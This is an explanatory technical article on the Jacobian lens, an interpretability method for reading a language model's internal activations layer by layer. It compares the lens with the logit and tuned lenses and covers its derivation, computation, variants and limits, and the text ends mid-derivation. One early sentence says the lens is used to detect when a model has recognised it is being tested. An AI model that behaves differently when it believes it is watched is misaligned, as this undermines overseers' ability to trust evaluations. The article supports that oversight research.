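# The Jacobian lens: reading concepts layer by layer in language models, and what the readings show

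## Residual streams, output scores and earlier lenses

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a method for reading the internal states of a language model as ranked lists of words. Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Most current language models are transformers, which compute each next word over many layers. The lens gives a separate list for every layer at every position in the text. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues use the lens to find which concepts a model has available partway through a computation, and to look for things that the finished text does not reveal, such as signs that a model has identified its situation as a test.

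One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the correct continuation is "8". To reach this answer by reasoning, a model has to identify the animal as a spider. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but a good lens should show this intermediate concept at some layer before the output.

### From tokens to scores

The model splits the prompt into tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. This changing vector is the residual stream at that token's position, and its value at a given layer is an activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and can contain tens of thousands in large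 ones.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. At the token "is", the model compares a "query" computed from that position's vector with a "key" from each position up to that point, turns the matches into weights, and adds in a weighted mix of what those positions have to offer. The flow runs forward only, so "webs" can influence "is" and never the reverse. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position by itself: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as

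$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so an activation is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector into scores. It first normalizes the vector, which means rescaling it to a standard size, apart from a few learned constants. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each token's score, called its logit, is the dot product of the normalized vector with that token's row, and it is large when the vector points along the row. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which yields probabilities.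 In the spider prompt, the model predicts the answer from the vector at the last position, "is", and it answers correctly if the row for "8" gives the largest dot product.

### Concepts as directions

A single coordinate of the residual stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that, setting normalization aside, one could rotate the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for concepts along directions, which are patterns spread over many coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions, with each weight giving the strength of one concept. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak one, which covers some. A good deal of evidence supports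 the weak version, but the strong version has several counterexamples, including concepts that a model spreads over several interacting subspaces.

A model may also hold more of these directions than its stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, a network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. It kept more than two, in overlapping directions, when the features were rarely active.

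The scheme works well only if features are rarely active together. If the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, switching on one feature at strength 1 gives a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the other two features (the cosines of 72 and 144 degrees). A small negative offset removes the positive errors, and a nonlinear output that sets negative values to zero removes the negative ones. But if two features that are not neighbours come on together, each of them reads only 0.19, while the inactive one between them reads 0.62. The idea that large language models store concepts this way is widely held but remains a hypothesis.

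Several standard tools look for such directions or act on them. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on labelled activations, for instance to tell Spanish text from French. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns a large dictionary of directions called features. Each activation can be approximated by adding up a few of these features. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for.

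Steering and ablation change the activation instead of reading it. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, and ablation subtracts the activation's component along $v$. If the model's answer then changes, that is evidence that the direction plays a causal role in producing it. This evidence is limited because a direction that controls a behaviour may not be the only representation of that behaviour, or a complete one, as Barez and colleagues note for refusal.

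### The logit lens

The first of the lenses dates from 2020, when a writer under the name nostalgebraist took the final step of OpenAI's GPT-2 and applied it to the activations of earlier layers:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

Sorting the scores gives a readout, a ranked list of tokens for that layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the procedure as setting to zero everything the remaining layers would have added.

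*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tests almost the same spider prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", on Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. The layers shown start at 15, and in the lower ones the logit lens gave generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" surfaced only after layer 26, and "eight" followed at layer 29. The intermediate concept, "spider", therefore does appear, but just before the answer.

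The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the coordinates that the unembedding matrix $W_U$ reads. For it to list "spider" at layer 20, the activation there has to point along the "spider" row of $W_U$, the direction that would make the model print "spider" if it stopped at that layer. But as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, later attention heads and MLPs can read the concept from any direction they have learned to read, and only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$. On the spider prompt, using that row is arguably even a disadvantage, because "spider" is the wrong output and a component along its row raises its score until a later layer cancels it. The additive stream gives some support for shared coordinates, since it lets a direction persist from layer to layer. That argument is strongest near the top of the stack, where few additions remain.

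The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but, as feared, poorly on several later models. Belrose and colleagues ran a sample passage through GPT-Neo-2.7B and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

They also measured a systematic bias in the intermediate readouts. If a readout were an unbiased early guess, its average probability for each token over a large corpus should match the finished model's average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, as measured by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of the same family but very different size, differ by 0.0068 bits.

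Part of the explanation was what Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. They compared the covariance of activations (roughly, which coordinates vary together) across the layers of Pythia 12B and found that it was less similar between layers that were further apart, often with a sharp change at the last layer.

### The tuned lens

Their remedy, the tuned lens, was to learn the change of coordinates. For each layer they trained a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, together called a translator, and put it in front of the old lens:

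$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector represents the average contribution of the later layers, which the logit lens sets to zero, and the matrix corrects for drift. Training freezes the model and adjusts only the translator to minimize the average KL divergence between the model's final output distribution and the tuned lens's distribution at the same position. Each translator is initialized to the identity, so the tuned lens starts as a logit lens. 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each were enough. The method reuses the model's $W_U$, so it avoids learning a new output matrix for every layer, which would need a row for each of the 50,000 to 250,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

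The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better, on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Belrose and colleagues also used ablation to check that the directions most important to the tuned lens tend to be important to the model's output.

The tuned lens can miss "spider" because its translators are trained to match the model's final distribution, which has "8" at the top at the token "is". Displaying "spider" does not reduce the training loss. If a linear map can already predict "8" from the activation at layer 20, a well-trained translator should show "8". Gurnee and colleagues report the same tendency on prompts with an unspoken intermediate, where the tuned lens shows the output instead. The method does what Belrose and colleagues wanted, which was to give the best available guess at the next token from each layer, but that guess is not an inventory of the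 concepts in play.

### From single relations to whole layers

Another approach obtains the map from the model's own derivatives, with no training at all. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how a model gets from a subject to a fact about it, for example from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" after the words "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be the activation at the subject's last token in some intermediate layer, $c$ the surrounding text, and $F(s,c)$ the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the next token. $F$ stands for everything the remaining layers do, nonlinear steps included. Close to a particular subject $s_0$ it nevertheless has a first-order approximation,

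$$F(s,c) \approx F(s_0,c) + W(s - s_0), \qquad W = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}.$$

$W$ is the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output coordinate $i$ changes with input coordinate $j$. Collecting the constant terms into one vector $b$ gives $Ws + b$.

A Jacobian of this kind describes a single prompt. Hernandez and colleagues computed $W$ and $b$ for eight examples of one relation, such as musicians and their instruments, averaged each, and tested whether the resulting fixed map worked for other subjects. They had to multiply $W$ by a constant greater than 1 because the raw estimate was too small, which they attributed to normalization. They decoded the map's output with the model's output step and counted how often its top token matched the model's top token.

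The match rate exceeded 60 percent for almost half of the 47 relations tested in the model GPT-J. Decoding $s$ directly, as the logit lens does, matched the model far less often. For some relations, such as company CEOs, the linear map failed even on cases that the model got right. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in a newer model, Olmo-3-7B, with 87.5 percent agreement for the capitals of countries and 7.5 percent for people's fathers. A first-order map of the remaining layers can thus be very good or nearly useless, depending on the relation.

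Hernandez and colleagues also inverted $W$ to calculate how to change the activation for "Miles Davis" so that the model would answer "guitar", Cat Stevens's instrument. Such edits often worked. They also built an "attribute lens", which applies one relation's map at every layer to show where the model has retrieved that attribute, sometimes even when the model doesn't state the fact in its output.

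The constant $b$ has a large influence on the map's output. It contains the average output over the example subjects, and Rohweder and colleagues observe that without the extra scaling of $W$, this average dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject. For relations between forms of a word, however, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that the mean Jacobian alone, without $b$, performs nearly as well as the full map in GPT-J and Llama-7b.

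The J-lens keeps the mean Jacobian but drops the constant and the restriction to a single relation. It averages over many unrelated prompts and many output positions, whereas Hernandez and colleagues used eight examples and only the position where the answer appears. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues ask which words a small change to the residual stream would make more likely, at the current position or any later one, on average over the range of contexts a model encounters. They compute one matrix per layer and apply it to the activation before the model's own normalization and unembedding. In the Gemma run from *J-Space*, which used a single prompt on a small model, "spiders" appears in the J-lens list at layer 21 and is at the top from layer 22 to layer 24, before the logit lens shows the animal at all.

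## The averaged effect of an activation on later outputs

The J-lens rests on an estimate of how the model's final-layer vectors would change if an activation in the middle of the model were slightly different. Take a text of $T$ tokens and add a small vector $\delta$ to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. At that position the residual stream carries $\delta$ upward, and each later layer adds its own response to it. Attention also passes the change on to later positions, but never to earlier ones. To first order, the final-layer vector at any position $t' \geq t$ shifts by

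$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx K_{t \to t'}\,\delta, \qquad K_{t \to t'} = \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

$K_{t \to t'}$ is a Jacobian, like the matrix $W$ that Hernandez and colleagues computed for single relations. In a model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, $K_{t \to t'}$ has almost 17 million entries. Each pair of positions has its own Jacobian, so a text of 128 tokens has 8,256 of them per layer.

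The text stays fixed, so a perturbation at "spins" can change the model's prediction five tokens later only through attention, not by changing the words in between.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a single-prompt Jacobian as a mixture of two things: the model's general disposition to verbalize a concept, and the use to which the model is putting that concept in the current context. To isolate the general part, they average over source positions, over all positions from the source onward, and over a corpus of prompts:

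$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[K_{t \to t'}\big] \qquad (t' \geq t).$$

The result is one square matrix per layer, the averaged Jacobian, with as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions.

### From the matrix to a list of words

To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's own last steps:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

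If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the J-lens would be the logit lens. The only difference is that $J_\ell$ accounts for how the later layers, on average, transform directions in the activation.

The derivation covers small changes, but the lens multiplies the whole activation by $J_\ell$. It therefore treats each component as if its effect grew in proportion to its size. Applying the Jacobian only to the difference between the activation and a reference activation would be closer to the calculus. Rohweder and colleagues built such a lens for named entities, but it was quite sensitive to the choice of reference entities, so they also tried a version without the subtraction.

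Each vocabulary token also gets a direction of its own. Write $w_q$ for the row of $W_U$ that belongs to token $q$. Before normalization, the token's score is

$$w_q \cdot (J_\ell h_\ell) = (J_\ell^\top w_q) \cdot h_\ell = v_q \cdot h_\ell.$$

The vector $v_q = J_\ell^\top w_q$ is the lens vector for token $q$, and the lens vectors of a layer are the rows of $W_U J_\ell$. A small step of a given size at that layer raises the token's average score most in the direction of $v_q$. Normalization divides all the scores by the same positive number, so ranking tokens by $v_q \cdot h_\ell$ gives the same order as the readout, apart from the effect of the few constants that the model learned for its normalization step. The dot product can therefore be used to check an activation for a single concept without ranking the whole vocabulary.

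A toy model with two dimensions and two tokens shows how the average can change a reading. Let "cat" have the output direction $(1,0)$ and "dog" the output direction $(0,1)$, and suppose the corpus consists of two contexts with the Jacobians

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 4\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{with average} \quad J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

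In the first context, the later layers add four times the second coordinate's value along "cat". In the second context, they add nothing. For the activation $(0,1)$, the logit lens gives "cat" a score of 0 and "dog" a score of 1, so it reads "dog". The J-lens first computes $J(0,1)^\top = (2,1)^\top$, which gives "cat" 2 and "dog" 1, so it reads "cat". The dot products of the activation with the lens vectors, $(1,2)$ for "cat" and $(0,1)$ for "dog", give the same scores.

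"Cat" correctly describes what this activation does in the first context but not in the second. If a share $p$ of the corpus resembled the first context, the top right entry of $J$ would be $4p$, and "cat" would rank first whenever $p$ exceeded one quarter. A readout can thus reflect an effect that is absent from most contexts if the effect is strong enough where it occurs.

### Computing the matrix

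Measuring each effect by perturbing the model would take a separate run for every coordinate at every layer and position. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, requires far less computation. In one backward pass, it finds the derivative of a single number that the network has computed with respect to every activation that contributed to that number.

In Gurnee and colleagues' pseudocode, the single number to differentiate is coordinate $i$ of the target layer's vector, summed over all positions in the prompt. One backward pass gives its gradient at every layer and position. At layer $\ell$ and position $t$, this gradient is row $i$ of the sum of $K_{t \to t'}$ over all $t' \geq t$, since positions before $t$ contribute zero. The algorithm averages the gradient over $t$ and stores it as row $i$ of that prompt's matrix for each layer. One pass per coordinate completes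 the prompt's matrices for all layers. The algorithm repeats this for every prompt, then averages each layer's matrices over the prompts. People call this "fitting" a lens, although it uses no labels and minimizes no loss.

The default corpus has 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, or 128,000 tokens. The tuned lens, with the settings used by Belrose and colleagues, trains on about 500 times as much text. But the J-lens requires many more passes over its text. With 4,096 coordinates, 1,000 prompts require about 4.1 million backward passes, which one would run in batches. Once the matrices have been computed, each reading requires one extra matrix multiplication.

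Fitting the lens is slow on small machines. The model card *jspace-lenses* records about 9 minutes per prompt for a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model on an Apple laptop. That run stopped after 40 prompts; the full 1,000 would have taken more than six days. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial chapter, reports that 100 prompts took about 11 hours on a laptop for a 0.8-billion-parameter model.

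Several shortcuts avoid the full computation. Backpropagating one word's score direction $w_q$ gives the lens vector for that word, with one backward pass per prompt instead of thousands. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation for Mac computers, also reads single activations without forming any matrix. It nudges the model along the activation and in the opposite direction, then compares the two sets of final vectors, averaged over the corpus. A different collection also titled *jspace-lenses* backpropagates 32 random combinations of the output coordinates instead of all 4,096 coordinates. This cuts the number of passes by a factor of 128 but adds sampling noise to the matrix entries.

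### Which positions count, and for how much

The formula has an expectation over pairs of positions, while the pseudocode sums over the later position and averages only over the earlier one. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the pseudocode computes

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=t}^{T} K_{t \to t'}.$$

There are $T(T+1)/2$ pairs with $t' \geq t$. If the expectation gives each pair the same weight, then $\hat J$ is exactly $(T+1)/2$ times the formula's result, which is a factor of 64.5 for 128 tokens. This factor doesn't affect a readout, because normalization removes it, but someone who steers by adding a fixed multiple of a lens vector to an activation has to know which scale the lens uses.

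The expectation could also mean drawing $t$ at random and then drawing $t'$ at random from $t$ and the positions after it. Under that weighting, the pseudocode does not match the formula, even up to a constant factor. With two tokens, the pairs are (1,1), (1,2) and (2,2). The pseudocode weights them equally, whereas the two-stage draw gives them weights of one quarter, one quarter and one half. With 128 tokens, the effects of positions on their own outputs get 4.2 percent of the total weight under the two-stage draw and 1.6 percent under the pseudocode.

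Like the pseudocode, the README of *jacobian-lens*, the code Anthropic released with the paper, describes summing over target positions and then averaging over source positions. The released lenses therefore weight all pairs of source and target positions equally. About three quarters of these pairs start in the first half of the prompt, because early positions have more positions after them.

The scale of a given lens can be identified from its matrix at the target layer. A perturbation there has no layers left to pass through, so its effect is the identity at its own position and zero elsewhere. The sum-then-average rule therefore gives exactly the identity matrix, which *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* also reports. A true average over pairs gives the identity times $2/(T+1)$, as *JLence* reports.

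The scale factor is the same for every prompt only if the prompts have equal length. If lengths vary, the sum over later positions has more terms for longer prompts, so these prompts influence the final average more than the formula implies.

A larger $J_\ell$ at one layer than at another is not evidence that the layer matters more. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) points out that one can rescale the residual stream by a different factor at each depth without changing the function the network computes. This rescaling does change the size of the averaged Jacobians.

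The average weights all pairs of positions equally, but some pairs contribute much more to it than others. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions in a prompt and found that a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the total. These pairs fall into two groups. In one, the target is at or very near the source, so the activation mostly prepares the next token or two. In the other, the source or target is one of a few special positions that either influence many later positions or are influenced by many earlier ones. The average therefore consists mainly of these two kinds of effect.

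Yan and colleagues also rebuilt the lens from only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the largest Jacobians, and report that it recovered correct intermediate concepts significantly more often. They take the remaining positions to be mostly noise. When they tried to separate the two groups by keeping or removing only the near-diagonal pairs, the two abilities improved and worsened together, so it is not yet clear that the groups have different functions. They describe this work as in progress.

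### Variants and their measured effects

Gurnee and colleagues tried alternatives to most of the choices in the recipe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, including the layer at which the effect is measured. The formula uses the final layer, but the default lens on Sonnet 4.5 uses the penultimate one. Including the final layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readouts, possibly because that layer specializes in calibrating the next-token prediction and holds less semantic content.

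Another alternative is to freeze the attention weights. A perturbation can change both the content that attention moves to later positions and the attention weights themselves, which are set by queries and keys. In the frozen version, the backward pass ignores the effect on queries and keys, so the weights stay as they were in the original run and only the content can change.

They also split the effect by target position. A present-only lens keeps only $t' = t$ and switches off attention between positions, which brings it closer to the logit lens. A future-only lens keeps only $t' > t$, so it isolates what an activation makes available to later positions.

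The last choice is how to combine the Jacobians, some of which are far larger than the rest. The default is the mean, but one can instead take the median of each matrix entry over the prompts, which removes effects that occur in fewer than half of them. If the toy example had a third context with an identity Jacobian, the top right entries would be 4, 0 and 0. The lens would still read "cat" using their mean of 1.33, but would read "dog" using their median of 0.

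Gurnee and colleagues compared five recipes, each with the mean and with the median. They measured how often the lens lists an intermediate concept that the experimenters know in advance, and how much the model's output changes when they remove the corresponding direction. The recipes performed fairly similarly. The penultimate target with the mean was slightly better at listing intermediates, and freezing the attention weights could increase the causal effect. On this model, the main results do not depend on one particular recipe.

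The choice of target layer can matter a lot in other architectures. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times. In one of them, Ouro, a lens aimed at the final state showed only punctuation in the first three loops. When the lens was aimed at the end of each loop instead, meaningful words appeared from the second loop on. The content was already present, but the averaged effect vanished between one loop and the next. *JLD* (2026), which adapts the lens to image encoders, also finds that the target matters. A lens computed from ten images had an overlap of 0.877 with one computed from 100 images, on a scale where 1 means identical subspaces. Aiming at the next block instead of the final output reduced the overlap to 0.510.

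In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) change the method itself by organizing the average by lag, the number of tokens between source and target. Their lags start at one, so the formula corresponds to the future-only lens. Before averaging, they multiply the Jacobian at lag $\tau$ by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$. With $\omega = 0$ this changes nothing, and the lens gives more weight to effects that stay steady from token to token. With $\omega = \pi$ the sign alternates at each step, so steady effects largely cancel and alternating ones add up. They have so far demonstrated this selectivity on a toy task.

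The R-lens leaves the model's forward pass unchanged and alters only the rules of the backward pass. For example, it may treat the divisor in a normalization step as a constant (*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, 2026). This can change which directions stand out, particularly in early layers. The collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes matched J-lenses and R-lenses for eight models, so the two can be compared directly.

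### How much text the average needs

Gurnee and colleagues varied the corpus from 1 to 1,000 prompts. With as few as 10, the J-lens already beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more prompts brought modest further gains. Ten prompts contain more than 82,000 pairs of positions, though these come from only ten texts. Restricting which texts or positions entered the average, for example by leaving out the first several tokens, gave no meaningful improvement.

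Results on open models are similar. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted lenses for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both images and text, on 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts. It then compared which layers had similarly arranged vectors in each lens. A broad division between early and late layers appeared with a single prompt, and the pattern from 100 prompts closely resembled the pattern from 1,000. This is a coarse test, because two lenses can show the same similarities between layers and still rank individual words differently.

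Measuring small differences between lenses requires an estimate of the noise. The Olmo 3 project, which fitted lenses at 24 points during one model's training, fitted two lenses to the same checkpoint using separate sets of 25 prompts and found a cosine similarity of 0.987 between them. Lenses from two checkpoints late in training, 1,814 steps apart, had a similarity of 0.9735. With 25 prompts, noise therefore accounts for a substantial part of the apparent difference between the checkpoints.

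The same project found that raw cosine similarity between lens vectors can be badly misleading. Lens vectors from an untrained, randomly initialized model had a cosine of 0.509 with those from the trained one. The additive residual stream carries every direction unchanged to later layers, which adds an identity matrix to every $J_\ell$ in both models. With that shared part subtracted, the cosine was 0.008.

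Many people who fit lenses track how far the running average moves as prompts are added. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports a final relative shift of about 0.005 for its Qwen lens after 1,000 prompts, and the 40-prompt laptop fit ended at about 0.05. A small shift is weak evidence of accuracy, because the thousandth prompt makes up only a thousandth of the average, whatever it contains. Comparing two lenses fitted on separate sets of prompts is a better test.

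### The released code and what a fit should record

*jacobian-lens* fits a lens on open-weight models, applies it and draws the table of readouts by layer and position. It can merge lenses fitted on separate batches of prompts, so several machines can share the work. According to the README, a lens fitted on about 100 prompts is usable. Anthropic released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence as a reference implementation and does not maintain it. The release includes Anthropic's evaluation prompts but no text corpus, so users have to choose their own.

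Many users don't fit a lens themselves. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the internals of language models, offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama. In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Neuronpedia's matrices on three models of 20 to 31 billion parameters to measure how highly the lens ranks the words of an agent's response just before the response starts. Such work inherits the settings of the original fit. According to the model card *jacobian lens*, Neuronpedia's lenses use the last layer as their target, the choice that sometimes produced noisier readouts on Sonnet 4.5.

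The settings differ between Jacobian lenses, but the lenses below all use sequences of up to 128 tokens. The Qwen settings come from the card *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*.

| Model | Text | Prompts | Target layer | Opening positions left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | pretraining-like sample | 1,000 | penultimate | none by default |
| Qwen3-8B | FineWeb | 1,000 | final | 16 |
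| Olmo 3 7B | sample of the Pile | 25 | penultimate | 4 |

Mistakes in these conventions are hard to notice. The maker of the Olmo lenses failed four times to match a published lens before succeeding, and every failed attempt gave plausible numbers. One error was using the residual stream as it enters a layer instead of as it leaves. This produced the neighbouring layer's lens, which had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the correct one, close enough that the difference could pass for noise. After the corrections, the similarity was 0.9984.

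A usable record of a fit includes the exact model version, the source and target layers, and whether "layer" means the state before or after that layer. It also includes the texts and how they were chosen, the number and length of the prompts, the positions left out, the averaging method and the numerical precision. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports much of this for its Minerva-7B lens, which was fitted on the first 100 of 1,000 sequences sampled at random, with a stated seed, from a dated copy of the Italian Wikipedia.

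Two checks catch errors in the computation. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity must reproduce the logit lens exactly, and multiplying a small perturbation by the Jacobian must predict the effect of actually applying that perturbation to the model. The perturbation must not be too small, because 32-bit arithmetic loses the small difference between two large numbers. On Gemma-2-9b, *JLence* had an error of about 0.5 percent with a step of 0.1, but 33 percent with a step of 0.001. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* passed both checks, the second with an error below one part in a million, but the replication still failed, so a correct computation does not guarantee useful readings on a particular model.

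## What averaging over contexts keeps and loses

The averaged Jacobian holds average rates of change, and a reading multiplies a whole activation by them. To see what that product describes, take one coordinate $x$ of an activation and one output $f(x)$. Four quantities describe how the output depends on $x$:

- The local derivative, $f'(x)$, is the rate of change at one value of $x$ in one context.
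- The average derivative, $\mathbb{E}[f'(x)]$, is the mean of those rates over a corpus. The J-lens uses this one.
- The finite effect, $f(x+\delta)-f(x)$, is the change in the output when a researcher moves $x$ by a definite amount $\delta$, as in steering or ablation.
- The least-squares slope, $\mathrm{Cov}(f(x),x)/\mathrm{Var}(x)$, belongs to the straight line that best predicts the output from $x$. The tuned lens is a relative of this, since its training also looks for the best prediction, although it measures error by KL divergence.

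If the output is a straight-line function of $x$ and depends on nothing else, all four give the same slope, but in a language model the slopes can differ.

### Three small examples

Suppose the output is $gx$, where $g$ is $+1$ in half the contexts and $-1$ in the other half, independently of $x$. Raising $x$ by 1 changes the output by 1 in every context, but it raises the output in half of them and lowers it in the other half, so the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 0. A text that reverses the meaning of what follows could have this effect; Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt announcing that "today is opposite day". If $g$ were $+1$ in three quarters of the contexts, the average would be 0.5, half the size of the effect in each context.

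Now let $f(x)=x^3$, with $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The derivative is $3x^2$, which averages 3. The least-squares slope is $\mathbb{E}[x^4]$, which is also 3. The two agree by Stein's lemma, discussed below. Finite steps still have a larger average effect than this slope predicts. A step of 1 raises $x^3$ by 4 on average instead of the predicted 3, and a step of 2 raises it by 14 instead of 6.

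If $x$ is instead $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, the same function $x^3$ has a derivative of 3 at both values, so the average derivative is 3. But $x^3=x$ at both values, so a line with slope 1 predicts the output perfectly. Changing $x$ from $-1$ to $+1$ also raises the output by 2 over a distance of 2, a rate of 1. The average derivative therefore gives the correct rate for a tiny change around either value, but three times the actual rate for a change from one value to the other.

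| Output and distribution of $x$ | Average derivative | Least-squares slope | Average effect of a step of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $gx$, with $g=\pm1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 (always $+1$ or $-1$) |
| $x^3$, standard normal | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| $x^3$, with $x=\pm1$ | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The average derivative and the slope in the last row still disagree when $x$ can take more than two values. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to $x$, the average derivative is 3.03 and the slope is 1.05.

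### Does averaging isolate a disposition?

Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over contexts to keep a general disposition to say a word and remove the word's use in any one prompt. Part of this is true by definition, because any set of matrices can be written as their mean plus deviations that average to zero. But the argument also requires that the mean reflect what happens across many contexts, that a disposition present in every context survive the averaging, and that rates for small changes apply to a whole activation.

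The first premise fails if a few contexts have very large effects in the same direction, as in the earlier toy model where the lens read "cat". Gurnee and colleagues note that Jacobians are sometimes heavy-tailed enough for the choice of estimator to matter. But their mean and median lenses performed similarly on Sonnet 4.5, so rare extremes probably don't account for most of the readouts in that model.

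The second premise fails in the $gx$ example, where the effect is present in every context but averages to zero. How often this happens in a real model has to be measured. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent or has no effect.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, gives a reason to prefer derivatives to regression. If an activation represents basketball, regression picks up whatever tends to accompany basketball at the final layer, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. An infinitesimal increase in "basketball" is too small to trigger that later processing, so the derivative should reflect what the activation already contains.

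I think this is right about computations that are switched off in a given context, but not about those already running. Take $f(x)=\max(0,x-1)$, which responds only above a threshold of 1. At $x=0$ the derivative is 0, even though a step of 3 would raise the output by 2. At $x=1.5$ the derivative is 1. The average derivative is the share of contexts above the threshold. If the circuit that turns "spider" into "8" is active in many corpus texts, the lens will include "8" too.

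According to the review, the method will probably also give noisy directions, with both false positives and missed concepts, and these errors will probably harm interventions more than readings. Ablating an inaccurate direction removes only part of the concept, and pushing harder to compensate also pushes along the incorrect part of the direction.

Averaging over more text reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't help when the average itself differs from the quantity one wants. In *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, refitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 barely changed the poor results.

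Ostrow and colleagues compared mean and individual Jacobians in four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They took 768 Jacobians from each model, running from the middle layer to the last layer and one token ahead, on texts that included Wikipedia articles, code, poems and recipes. They compared the directions each matrix amplifies most and the factors by which it stretches them (its largest singular values). The mean differed markedly from the individual matrices.

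The mean of several matrices can act unlike any of them. For example, if one matrix keeps the first coordinate and erases the second, and another does the reverse, their mean halves both. This is consistent with the case for averaging, which predicts that context-specific structure will disappear, but it means that a result "on average across contexts" doesn't describe a typical context.

### Stein's lemma and the best linear prediction

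In "Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts", Yan and colleagues argue that the J-lens approximates the best linear prediction of future final-layer vectors. They define $f(h)$ as the expected final-layer vector over the current and later positions, given the activation $h$. If $h$ has covariance $\Sigma$, the least-squares map is

$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

The link to derivatives comes from integration by parts. In one dimension, with density $p$,

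$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x)] = \int f'(x)\,p(x)\,dx = -\int f(x)\,p'(x)\,dx,$$

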